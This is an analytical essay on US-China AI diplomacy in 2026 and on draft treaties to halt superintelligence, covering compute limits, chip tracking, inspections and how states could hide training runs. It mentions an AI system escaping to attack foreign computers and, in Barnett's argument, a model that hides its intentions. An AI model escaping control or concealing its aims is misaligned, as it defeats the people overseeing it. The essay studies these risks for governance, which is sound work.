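Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Bessent told a gala in New York on 10 November that the United States had begun work on a new round of AI dialogue with China. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that the talks would cover an incident channel and how to assess advanced models before deployment. A week later, the talks had not yet taken place, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement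 explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the talks as set for that month.

By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the round had taken place. Officials may have met quietly in the week of the Shenzhen summit, since Bessent was there with Trump, but neither side published a result. It is too early to count the round as an achievement.

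### Humans in charge of military AI

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Trump named super intelligence, along with agriculture and energy, as an area for more cooperation. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The account does not mention military AI.

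The account of the military AI agreement comes from Bessent, who gave it in a television interview the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called the agreement one of the major achievements of Trump's trip. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but then said that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Taken literally, the first version would cover a ship's defences firing automatically at an incoming missile, while the second might cover only the decision to attack. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

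Xi and President Joe Biden set a precedent in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement would cover far more, but there is much less public evidence for it.

The promise to keep humans in the decision to strike would also be very hard to check. A weapon that waits for a human to approve each strike can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software change could turn one into the other. For now the promise relies mostly on self-interest, because no government wants a machine to start a war by mistake. The incentive to keep it would weaken in a crisis, when the side that took humans out of the decision could react faster.

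### The ladder of agreements

Amodei's September essay ranks possible agreements between the United States and China from easiest to hardest. The table compares the results of 2026 with this ranking.

| Agreement | What each side would have to accept | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on narrow and plainly dangerous uses | Giving up something it hardly wants | The promise on military AI, as Bessent described it |
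| Shared testing before release | Common standards, and perhaps some foreign knowledge of its models | A subject for talks, with no agreement |
| A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Checks on research inside its companies | None |
| Full pacing or a pause | Giving up progress that it could have used | None, and both governments have dismissed the idea |

The dialogue and the incident channel belong below the whole ladder, because they restrict nothing.

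Even minimal agreements vary a good deal in how much they require. Amodei told CBS that, at a bare minimum, both countries should promise not to use AI to develop biological weapons. Both already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing such weapons by any means, so the promise would require them to change almost nothing. Downs and colleagues would call this a treaty with very little depth. A promise to stop *other people* from building such weapons with AI would be much deeper, because each government would have to make its own companies adopt safeguards, including companies whose models anyone can download.

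Shared testing is the next step after incident reporting, and Abiri argues in Caixin that the two governments should discuss it next. Incident reports are useful only after something has gone wrong, so he wants the governments to discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. He sees an obstacle in current American policy.

This step could be easier than it looks. The governments could begin by exchanging test methods. Each could then test its own companies' models in a similar way without seeing the other's. China would learn little about how American companies build their models from seeing an American test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. But neither government would know from common methods whether the other had run the tests honestly, and a speed limit would require that assurance.

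### Why warnings come before limits

A warning can pay for itself even between rivals who fully intend to race. Suppose an AI system built in country A escapes and attacks computers in country B, and officials in B might take it for a deliberate attack. A warning reduces the chance of that mistake by *d*. If the resulting crisis would cost A an amount *L*, and admitting the accident costs A an amount *c* in embarrassment and lost secrets, A should send the warning whenever

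*d* × *L* > *c*.

If a warning cuts the chance of a mistake from 20% to 5%, and a crisis would be a loss of 100 for A, the warning is worth 15. A should send it unless the admission would do A more harm than that. This calculation does not include *p*, A's estimate in the stag hunt of the chance that B will pace, so A can do better by sending the warning even if it is certain that B will race.

Warnings also reveal less than inspections do, because the sender decides what to disclose. An inspector enforcing a speed limit would have to look at the research itself and might learn who was ahead. Warnings don't require any company to slow down or stop selling anything, either.

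The arrangement has weaknesses. If A keeps quiet about an accident, B may never find out, so A can easily defect. A government can pass on only what its own companies tell it, so the channel depends on domestic reporting rules. A state could also launch an attack and call it an accident. Officials need some experience of each other's honesty before they can rely on such a message. This supports the argument by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, for regular talks before an emergency.

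The Chinese aims for November would deal with part of this. Yuyuan Tantian wants consequences for a side that fails to report, which would be the first enforcement in any AI agreement between the two countries. It also argues that nobody can work out how the risks are changing without a record of cases, which depends on reports. That record would help in setting limits later, but in the meantime it would help each government protect itself.

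### What each government wants

Trump has bluntly opposed a slowdown. Two days after Amodei's essay, he posted that the only guardrail America needs is a strong and smart president, and that "Whoever wins AI, wins!" He then told an audience by phone that nothing Amodei had said would stop American progress. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that the new dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

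His officials want to make the race less dangerous and still win it. In the interview about Shenzhen, Bessent said that the best defence against cyberattacks using Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The most advanced chip that China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which is in the company's second tier. According to Huxiu, Greer said that these controls were not on the agenda in September.

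Chinese officials also reject a slowdown, but they don't oppose rules. On the same day as Trump's post, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would get in the way of sound global governance. Ten days later, Xi called for human control of AI and joint action against its misuse at the White House, according to Li and Yan (2026) in *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈*. He also said the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, a fairly clear reference to American restrictions.

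China would prefer to make AI rules at the United Nations. After the September summit, a foreign reporter suggested to Guo that the new dialogue reflected the narrower American approach, and asked whether China was changing its position. Guo answered that China has always wanted the UN to be the main channel (Sputnik, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, 2026), and added that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). So Beijing could accept a small bilateral deal without giving up its larger aim. In November, a reporter asked about an AI supply-chain pact the United States had signed with nine countries. The ministry replied that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles in AI (Zeng, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026).

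Many people in China see the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to protect the American lead. Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong told Forlini that Amodei's essay was "self-serving" and came just as that lead was shrinking. The Huxiu commentary cites a comparison in Stanford's 2026 AI Index in which the best American model would beat the best Chinese one in only about 55% of head-to-head votes. The comparison uses models from early in the year, and votes on chatbot answers are weak evidence of who is ahead in automating research. Still, a country that believes it has almost caught up will not want to slow down. In July, some Chinese commentators claimed that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing, Asia Times reported.

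Amodei wants a joint speed limit, but he also wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, which makes his offer harder to accept. To the Chinese government, the offer looks like a request to slow down and stay behind. Access to chips is probably the most valuable thing the United States could offer in return for a limit, but neither Amodei nor the Trump administration wants to offer it.

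In October, China drafted its own export controls on AI. Such controls could give Beijing something to trade in negotiations. They would also require officials to learn more about what Chinese developers have built, and officials would need that knowledge to enforce any limit at home.

Critics in each country fear that a slowdown would help the other. Americans who say it would give China the lead usually assume that the United States would slow down alone. Chinese critics are concerned about a joint limit that freezes the present gap. A fixed ceiling on capability would address the Chinese concern, because China could keep advancing until it reached the ceiling. But the United States would then give up its lead, so the two governments would have to negotiate the size of the gap as well as the speed of development.

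### Steps towards limits, or a substitute for them?

On a hopeful reading, the two governments are slowly moving toward closer cooperation. They agreed to talk in May, held their first talks and announced a channel in September, and by November were discussing military AI and testing before deployment. The definitions China wants for incident reports would also be useful for a speed limit, since both require agreement on what counts as a serious loss of control. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing-based Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal relationship. Yuyuan Tantian talked to people on both sides and found more optimism about cooperation than a few months earlier.

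The other reading is that the talks make it easier to keep racing. Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the promise on military AI. The Huxiu commentary compares the channel to an arrangement for handling crashes without interfering with the race.

The stag hunt shows why this could matter. When both sides race, each gets a payoff of 2, partly because of the danger of accidents. Suppose a reliable hotline raises that to 2.5 and changes nothing else. A must now be about 71% sure that B will pace before pacing makes sense, up from 67%. Unless the talks also raise A's confidence in B by about five percentage points, they leave the two countries further from a slowdown. The hotline would still make everyone safer if the race continued, but its success would not mean that limits were coming.

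The second reading fits the American government's stated intentions better, since Kratsios ruled out moving from dialogue to global governance within days of the announcement. China's position is more open to global governance, though more to common rules than to slower development. The hopeful reading depends on work that neither government has yet shown in public, such as a shared definition of an incident or a first warning that one side sent even though it hurt its own interests. Both leaders could also change their minds after a frightening accident, and a working channel would then save time.

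Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have a tariff truce to settle.

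## A treaty to stop superintelligence

The agreements the United States and China reached in 2026 let both countries develop AI as fast as they like. The most ambitious governance plans would have them and everyone else stop before anyone builds superintelligence.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has published a full draft of such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. Scher and colleagues fear that superintelligence built with today's methods would lead to human extinction, and they want a halt that lasts until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. They admit the political will for this does not yet exist.

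A halt has to be nearly universal, because any capable country that stayed out could continue alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next contender would probably need a couple of years. Their plan therefore starts with the United States and China, which would use their combined influence to bring in other countries.

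### How the draft treaty works

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide unanimously. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, inspect data centres and update the technical rules. The body's director-general could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

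The central rule limits training compute, counted as the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run on site, and it may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ in further training of an existing model | Prohibited |

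Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they limit compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. For a similar reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also focuses on compute instead of abilities. It proposes excluding hardware too weak for a large training run, such as home computers, and checking how people use the rest.

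The ceiling is low, since developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, and the technical body could authorise larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

The treaty controls chips to make the limit enforceable. Within 120 days, each member would have to find every cluster in its territory more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) and place it in a declared, monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them.

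The treaty also restricts research. Better methods let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a limit on compute alone would gradually become less effective. Members would ban or closely supervise work on more efficient training, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster AI chips. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They acknowledge that a government could abuse such powers, but think an unchecked race carries more risk of tyranny.

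The research rules are now the most outdated part of the draft treaty. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing AI research much by themselves. They warned that if models could do so, a treaty would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive. A year later, AI systems were doing much more of that research. A treaty signed now would need much stronger checks on the everyday use of large data centres than the 2025 draft provides.

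### Who could inspect and punish the two leaders?

A member that suspects cheating can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. The host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's decision, up to 20 times a year. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty.

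Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty has a stronger rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. An AI treaty could copy this rule, though two governments that agree to be the only members of a council presumably want their vetoes.

The draft partly makes up for the vetoes by giving both governments everything the technical body learns and committing each to gather its own intelligence. China and the United States would rely on their own spies and satellites, and on inspectors already stationed at declared sites, to catch each other cheating.

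Countries that did not join the treaty would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If any country tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its facilities. They would have to explain any attack publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat was gone. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents these rules as a way to avoid war, since a state that feared for its survival might attack even without a treaty, and the treaty gives it other measures to try first.

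Members promise not to retaliate for a justified attack, but countries outside the treaty do not. The threat of attack is believable against a weak state but much less so against a nuclear power. The draft effectively assumes that all the nuclear powers with serious AI programmes will join.

### Two plans with a gentler start

*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would first pass laws that require licenses for advanced AI development and ban its most dangerous forms. They would then build international institutions to keep rivalry from undoing those laws, and finally develop AI that people can control. One country could begin this plan alone, whereas MIRI's draft starts with an agreement between the two great powers.

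ControlAI's plan also sets looser limits than MIRI's. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), it would require a licence for training above 10²⁵ operations and prohibit training above 10²⁷, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling. The ban would now miss a lot of training, including that of most Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, which used less than 10²⁶ operations. The plan would therefore depend on officials being willing to refuse licences.

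The plan also sets four safety conditions, one of which is that no AI system may improve another. *Note 1* (2024), a critique of the plan, called the conditions costly and probably unpopular. In an online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, one of its authors replied that this condition covered only "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation, and not ordinary hand-written software. The critic answered that nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, is produced that way. Developers now rely heavily on AI in their own research, which makes the condition more relevant and more costly than it was then.

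Under a third plan, nobody would have to stop until there was evidence of danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with a compute threshold that triggers audits of a developer's model, security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes would run the audits and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* lists loss of control among the risks that could lead to a pause.

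This conditional treaty would be easier to sign, but it postpones the hardest decision until a company has a valuable model and a government wants to use it. It also needs tests that can show conclusively whether a system is safe or dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues report that the British institute itself thinks evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Anthropic found with biology that passing a test of dangerous knowledge does not prove a model is dangerous either. Rival governments would have more reason than a single company to interpret an ambiguous result in their own favour.

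The plan relies on cooperation between institutes, none of which was Chinese when Scholefield and colleagues listed them in early 2025. Without China, the network could pause only the developers in its member countries.

Plans of this kind set widely different thresholds for regulation. A review by Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds ranging from 10²¹ operations, proposed in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), to 10²⁵. Andrea Miotti was later the lead author of *A Narrow Path*, which sets much higher limits than his 2023 proposal. The thresholds are guesses about where danger begins, and they also determine how hard the treaty would be to police.

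### What inspectors can count

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of verifying an AI treaty into three jobs: watching the chips that members declare, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones.

Monitoring declared chips is mostly a matter of effort. Inspectors can install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the work an operator reports. They can also fit slow cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs far more traffic between chips than running a finished model, so slow cables allow a data centre to serve customers but not to train a large model. As a last resort, inspectors can have the power cut off.

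New chips are also fairly easy to track, because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC produces almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. China is building its own supply chain, so its consent to a treaty matters more each year. Including Taiwan is awkward because Beijing does not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an existing arrangement under which Taiwan admits nuclear inspectors without being a party to the nuclear treaty.

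Finding hidden chips is much harder. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but its survey of large data centres located only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can spot a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or big chillers, which look odd on such a small building. One automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. Electricity records also have limits, because smelters, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines use a lot of power around the clock too.

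The next table combines these findings with a calculation by Scher and colleagues that 16 H100s running at half their top speed would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The other times follow from this one if larger clusters run equally efficiently.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ (MIRI's ceiling) | Time to reach 10²⁷ (ControlAI's ceiling) | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
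| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | Almost nothing |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Unusual cooling equipment, visible to satellites |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | A huge building and power supply |

A treaty has to trade ease of verification against margin of safety. A high ceiling is easier to verify because a cheat would need a very large site to exceed it in a reasonable time. MIRI's lower ceiling leaves a wider margin of safety, but a cheat could exceed it from a container in four months.

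Further training of existing models is even harder to police. Anyone can download powerful open models, and much recent progress has come from the later stages of training. At the same speed, a cluster of 16 H100s, which the draft leaves unmonitored, would pass the limit of 10²³ operations in about ten weeks. Scher and colleagues say the technical body might have to lower the threshold to 8 chips, but that would only double the time to about twenty weeks.

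A determined state could also hide a bigger site underground or inside a factory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that with active concealment, nobody could rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They base this on public research, and intelligence agencies may do better. Whistleblowers would help, and the draft offers them asylum, but a small site has fewer staff who might talk.

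### Why a fixed limit gets weaker

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 10,000 in two years, 1,000 in four and 100 in a little over six. A project that any spy satellite could find today would then fit in a container.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that after a treaty came into force could make many unmonitored clusters dangerous at once.

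A treaty can respond by regularly lowering its limits, by slowing the research, or both. Lower limits cover more owners of smaller clusters, and past a certain point the treaty would have to regulate home computers. Scher and colleagues reject that as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they reluctantly propose restricting research. ControlAI's goal of 20 years looks very hard to reach without some restriction on research, because threefold gains every year would reduce the compute needed by a factor of more than three billion over that time.

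Research is harder to detect than chips because a new training method may exist only in a few people's heads or in a short file, and a small team could test it on legal hardware. Inspectors might later catch a developer using an unlisted method in a monitored training run. Treaty members could also cut research funding and restrict publication. This would slow most researchers, since few want to break the law, but would have less effect on a secret government laboratory.

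Chips typically last only a few years, so a secret stockpile would shrink if inspectors tracked all new production. The danger would be greatest in the early years, and would rise again if algorithms improved faster than the old chips failed.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Even a verification method that works may be unacceptable to the country being inspected. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring is the main reason rivals so rarely agree to limit their weapons. Inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is not cheating, but the same information can help its rival attack it. If reassuring one side requires more intrusive inspections than the other can safely allow, both keep arming, even though both would prefer a deal.

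Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers during the Cold War. Iraq had reason to fear that inspectors looking for banned weapons would also learn which sites to bomb.

The payoffs used earlier show how this could prevent an AI treaty. Suppose a state would gain 3 by cheating undetected and lose 1 if inspectors caught it. Cheating has no expected gain once inspectors catch at least three-quarters of breaches. Pacing together is worth 4 and racing is worth 2, so each state would accept inspections if the secrets they exposed were worth less than 2. If watching a few huge data centres is enough to catch three-quarters of breaches and exposes secrets worth 1, a treaty is possible. If inspectors have to search every building that could hold a container, including military bases, the exposed secrets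 might be worth 3, and the states would not agree to a treaty.

As the compute limit falls, inspectors have more work and the searches needed to enforce the limit become more intrusive, so a deal that was acceptable in its first year may no longer be acceptable by its fifth.

Inspecting AI data centres poses an extra difficulty, because a single one may hold a company's trade secrets, its customers' data and a military's plans. The draft treaty lets members keep foreign inspectors farther from sensitive sites and rely more on automatic checks there. Many governments would insist on this provision, but a government that wanted to cheat would do so at one of these sites.

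Technology could make the trade-off less severe. Slow cables, for instance, let an inspector confirm, without looking at anything on the chips, that a data centre can't train a large model. Secure devices built into the chips could eventually report only what kind of work the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues think versions that could resist a capable state are two to five years away, and they saw little progress in the year before they wrote. Funding this work would be useful under almost any plan, because each improvement lets inspectors learn more about compliance and less about everything else.

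### Would breaking out be easy and rewarding?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called an international AI treaty "fanciful" in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that it would be unstable because countries could easily break out of its restrictions and would have strong incentives to do so. In a short reply, Stephen Clare disputed both premises and complained that Aschenbrenner had devoted only about 140 words of a 160-page essay to the subject.

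How easily a country could break out of the treaty depends on how far the treaty's ceiling is below the dangerous level. Under the draft, an accused country has five days to explain itself. In that time, a site with 10,000 H100s could do several times the computation MIRI's ceiling allows. But if building superintelligence took 10²⁷ operations, the same site would need three years, and other countries would have time to respond. If today's best models are already close to dangerous, those countries might have only weeks.

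Clare points out that inspections, controls on cloud computing and devices built into chips could all make a breakout harder. Scher and colleagues add stronger options. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's data centres, or they could keep their largest clusters in third countries. Destroying the chips and the factories would be the surest method, since a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft allows chips to remain because existing AI is so useful, and it accepts a shorter warning time as a result.

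The draft treaty requires a country to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters before withdrawing. The other members could probably force a small country to comply, but nobody could force the United States or China.

Aschenbrenner's other premise, that a breakout would be worthwhile, depends on what a lone racer would gain. Clare answers that leaders may come to see an all-out race as more dangerous than losing the chance to win one, and that a credible promise to share the benefits of AI could make cooperation more attractive. A treaty requires leaders to believe that winning the race would be too dangerous to be worth it, and in 2026 neither Trump nor Xi acted as if he believed this.

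Aschenbrenner's conclusion needs both premises, because a treaty can survive if nobody wants to break it or if cheating is slow and visible. His argument is strongest in the situation he expected, where AI systems are about to automate research and a few months' lead could be decisive. It is therefore a better argument for acting early than for dismissing treaties altogether.

Clare also argues that cooperation can be partial. Even during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear arms, missile defences and the spread of nuclear weapons. So bitter rivals can make agreements, but those agreements mostly covered things each side could check from a distance. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. The 1972 limits applied to missile launchers, which satellites could count. No Cold War treaty stopped the superpowers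 from doing weapons research.

The main Cold War arms agreements did not last forever either. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, after 30 years, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after 32. Thirty years would be a great success for an AI treaty if researchers used the time well. But an AI treaty would have to withstand a stronger temptation to break it, because an AI breakout might be decisive, whereas a few extra missiles would not have decided the Cold War.

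MIRI also expects governments to start with small steps. In its suggested sequence, the United States and China first promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure and begin tracking chips at home. They then set up secure channels and tell each other about major training runs before they negotiate limits. The incident channel announced in September belongs to the second stage, but neither government has made the infrastructure promise. MIRI thinks a crisis could speed up this process, which is one reason to have a draft treaty ready.

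### A halt inside China

A treaty that Beijing signed would still have to work inside China. One red-team study, which looks for a plan's weak points, examined how *A Narrow Path* would work in China's political system and found four doubtful assumptions in the plan.

ControlAI wants national regulators with "adequate independence" from politics and the power to shut down projects or dissolve companies. But Chinese regulators answer to the Party and can face pressure from local governments and favoured companies. In 2020, for example, the securities regulator blocked the stock-market listing of the finance company Ant Group at the last minute, after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulation.

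The plan also assumes that local officials will carry out national policy. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. That changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. A provincial government might protect a prestigious AI company in the same way.

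Companies may not police themselves either. In a scenario from the study, a Chinese developer trains several models below the threshold, partly on smuggled chips, and then combines them into a much more capable one while its review board signs the paperwork. According to the study, weak liability and fierce competition make this kind of evasion more likely in China, though it could happen anywhere.

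The last assumption is that China's leaders will continue to want the treaty. China's need for foreign chips gives it a strong reason to comply, but that reason disappears once China can make its own.

These are arguments from analogy, and no experiment could confirm them in advance. But the Ant Group case also shows that the central government can stop a powerful company overnight, which is what a halt requires. The difficulty would come in the following years, when officials lost interest and local exceptions built up.

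China's civil nuclear regulators are not independent either, but they work well with international inspectors. The study therefore suggests that an AI treaty could ask for competent staff, central inspection teams and foreign observers instead of independent regulators. It could also use the Party committees already inside technology companies. To keep China's leaders committed, the treaty could offer them access to advanced chips and a share of the benefits from safe AI. The United States would have to change course as well, since the Trump administration tightened chip controls just before the November summit. According to the study, the United States and its AI companies may currently be the bigger obstacle.

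### Three precedents

Three older treaties gave different answers to the four questions that any governance plan has to face.

| | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Biological Weapons Convention (1975) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed? | 191 parties, but not India, Israel or Pakistan | Every member of the United Nations | Most countries |
| How do others check? | Inspectors, cameras and seals at declared sites | Reports on production and trade, and samples of the air | Voluntary reports, with no inspectorate |
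| What happens to defectors and outsiders? | Possible UN sanctions | Trade restrictions for outsiders, and help for members that struggle to comply | A complaint to the UN Security Council |
| What powers does it create? | An agency that inspects but cannot punish | Majority votes that can tighten some limits for everyone | Almost none |

AI proposals copy the nuclear treaty more than any other model. Nuclear material, like advanced chips, passes through a few specialised facilities where inspectors can monitor it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 sites with about 1,400 cameras. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes building a similar agency for AI in five phases, beginning with tests of frontier models and ending with trial inspections of data centres.

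An AI halt would differ from the nuclear treaty in two ways. The treaty let five countries keep their weapons while its other members went without, but a halt would ask those in the lead to stop first. The computing power needed to reach a given AI capability also falls by two-thirds every year, while the uranium needed for a bomb does not. Even the nuclear treaty did not stop North Korea, which joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions have not made it give up its weapons.

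The Montreal Protocol made countries phase out products they were already using, and it restricted trade with non-members. A superintelligence treaty could use similar trade restrictions. As MIRI proposes, joining the treaty could be the only legal way to get advanced chips, which would work as long as the members controlled the supply. But industry found affordable substitutes for most of the chemicals banned under the Montreal Protocol, while narrow AI tools for medicine or engineering could replace only some of what people want from superintelligence, and not the military advantage.

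Scientists can also detect illegal emissions of ozone-destroying gases. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of a banned gas, and the following year researchers traced much of it to eastern China by sampling the air in neighbouring countries. A secret training run is harder to detect because it gives off only heat, which looks the same as the heat from any other machine.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for the parts of an AI treaty that are hard to verify. Like AI research, biology has many peaceful uses and can take place in small laboratories. The Soviet Union helped to found the convention, then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for well over a decade, which Russia's president admitted only in 1992. Without inspectors, a ban on AI research would invite similar cheating. MIRI's draft treaty provides for inspectors, but they would find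 a large data centre much more easily than a few scientists with a new idea.

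## The objection that a global halt would endanger freedom

MIRI's draft treaty would let inspectors interview AI researchers and track where they work, and as a last resort it would let members bomb a data centre. Some critics of a global halt fear that powers like these would do more harm than the AI systems they are supposed to prevent. Their argument has four steps:

1. A halt can last only if it covers every country.
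2. Covering every country takes wide surveillance and the use of force.
3. People who hold such powers tend to keep them and abuse them.
4. A permanent tyranny would itself be a catastrophe, comparable to human extinction.

Much of the argument comes from an online debate in September 2023. According to Scott Alexander's summary, *Pause For Thought* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a "pause" meant, whether it was possible and whether it would help. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause, warned in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a government powerful enough to enforce a worldwide ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. She left the details to Matthew Barnett, who made the case at length in the same debate.

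### Would every country have to take part?

Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, compares halting AI with preventing tax havens. Governments share a strong interest in taxing capital, but any country that sets a low rate attracts money from the others, and repeated international efforts have failed to stop this. A country would gain far more by building AI while all the others held back, and Barnett thinks it could become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He concludes that a halt of more than a few decades would probably need a world government, and that creating one might mean war with countries that refused to join.

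This is an argument against a very long halt. Barnett says he is "quite uncertain" about a brief one, which would need fewer members. The United States and China could halt for a year without anyone else's consent if the next contender is a couple of years behind them, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025.

Barnett replies that temporary halts tend to grow. Germany suspended some nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. He expects a halt on AI to be hard to lift for two reasons. No developer could prove within a few months that its model was safe, because a system might hide its intentions. A longer halt would also mean a larger jump in capability when it ended, which would make leaders nervous about ending it. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced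 AI by more than ten years.

His own examples are mixed. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. The bans on above-ground nuclear tests and human cloning have lasted much longer, without a world government or a police state to maintain them. A ban on AI would be harder to maintain because AI is far more profitable than either, but these cases show that a ban can be indefinite without being tyrannical.

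### How many people would inspectors have to watch?

Whether a global halt would endanger freedom depends on how much it costs to build a dangerous system. In 2023 Barnett estimated that 10²⁴ operations, which he thought might eventually be enough to train human-level AI, cost about $1 million. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even a ban that made chips ten times as expensive would lose its effect in about a decade. Training methods improve faster still, often through small experiments and published papers. Barnett argues that to stop those improvements, the world would need a police force that suppressed "what is ordinarily considered free speech".

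Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analytics company Palantir, goes further. In *Part II* of a 2024 Hoover Institution interview, he said that stopping everyone from programming AI would mean having to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".

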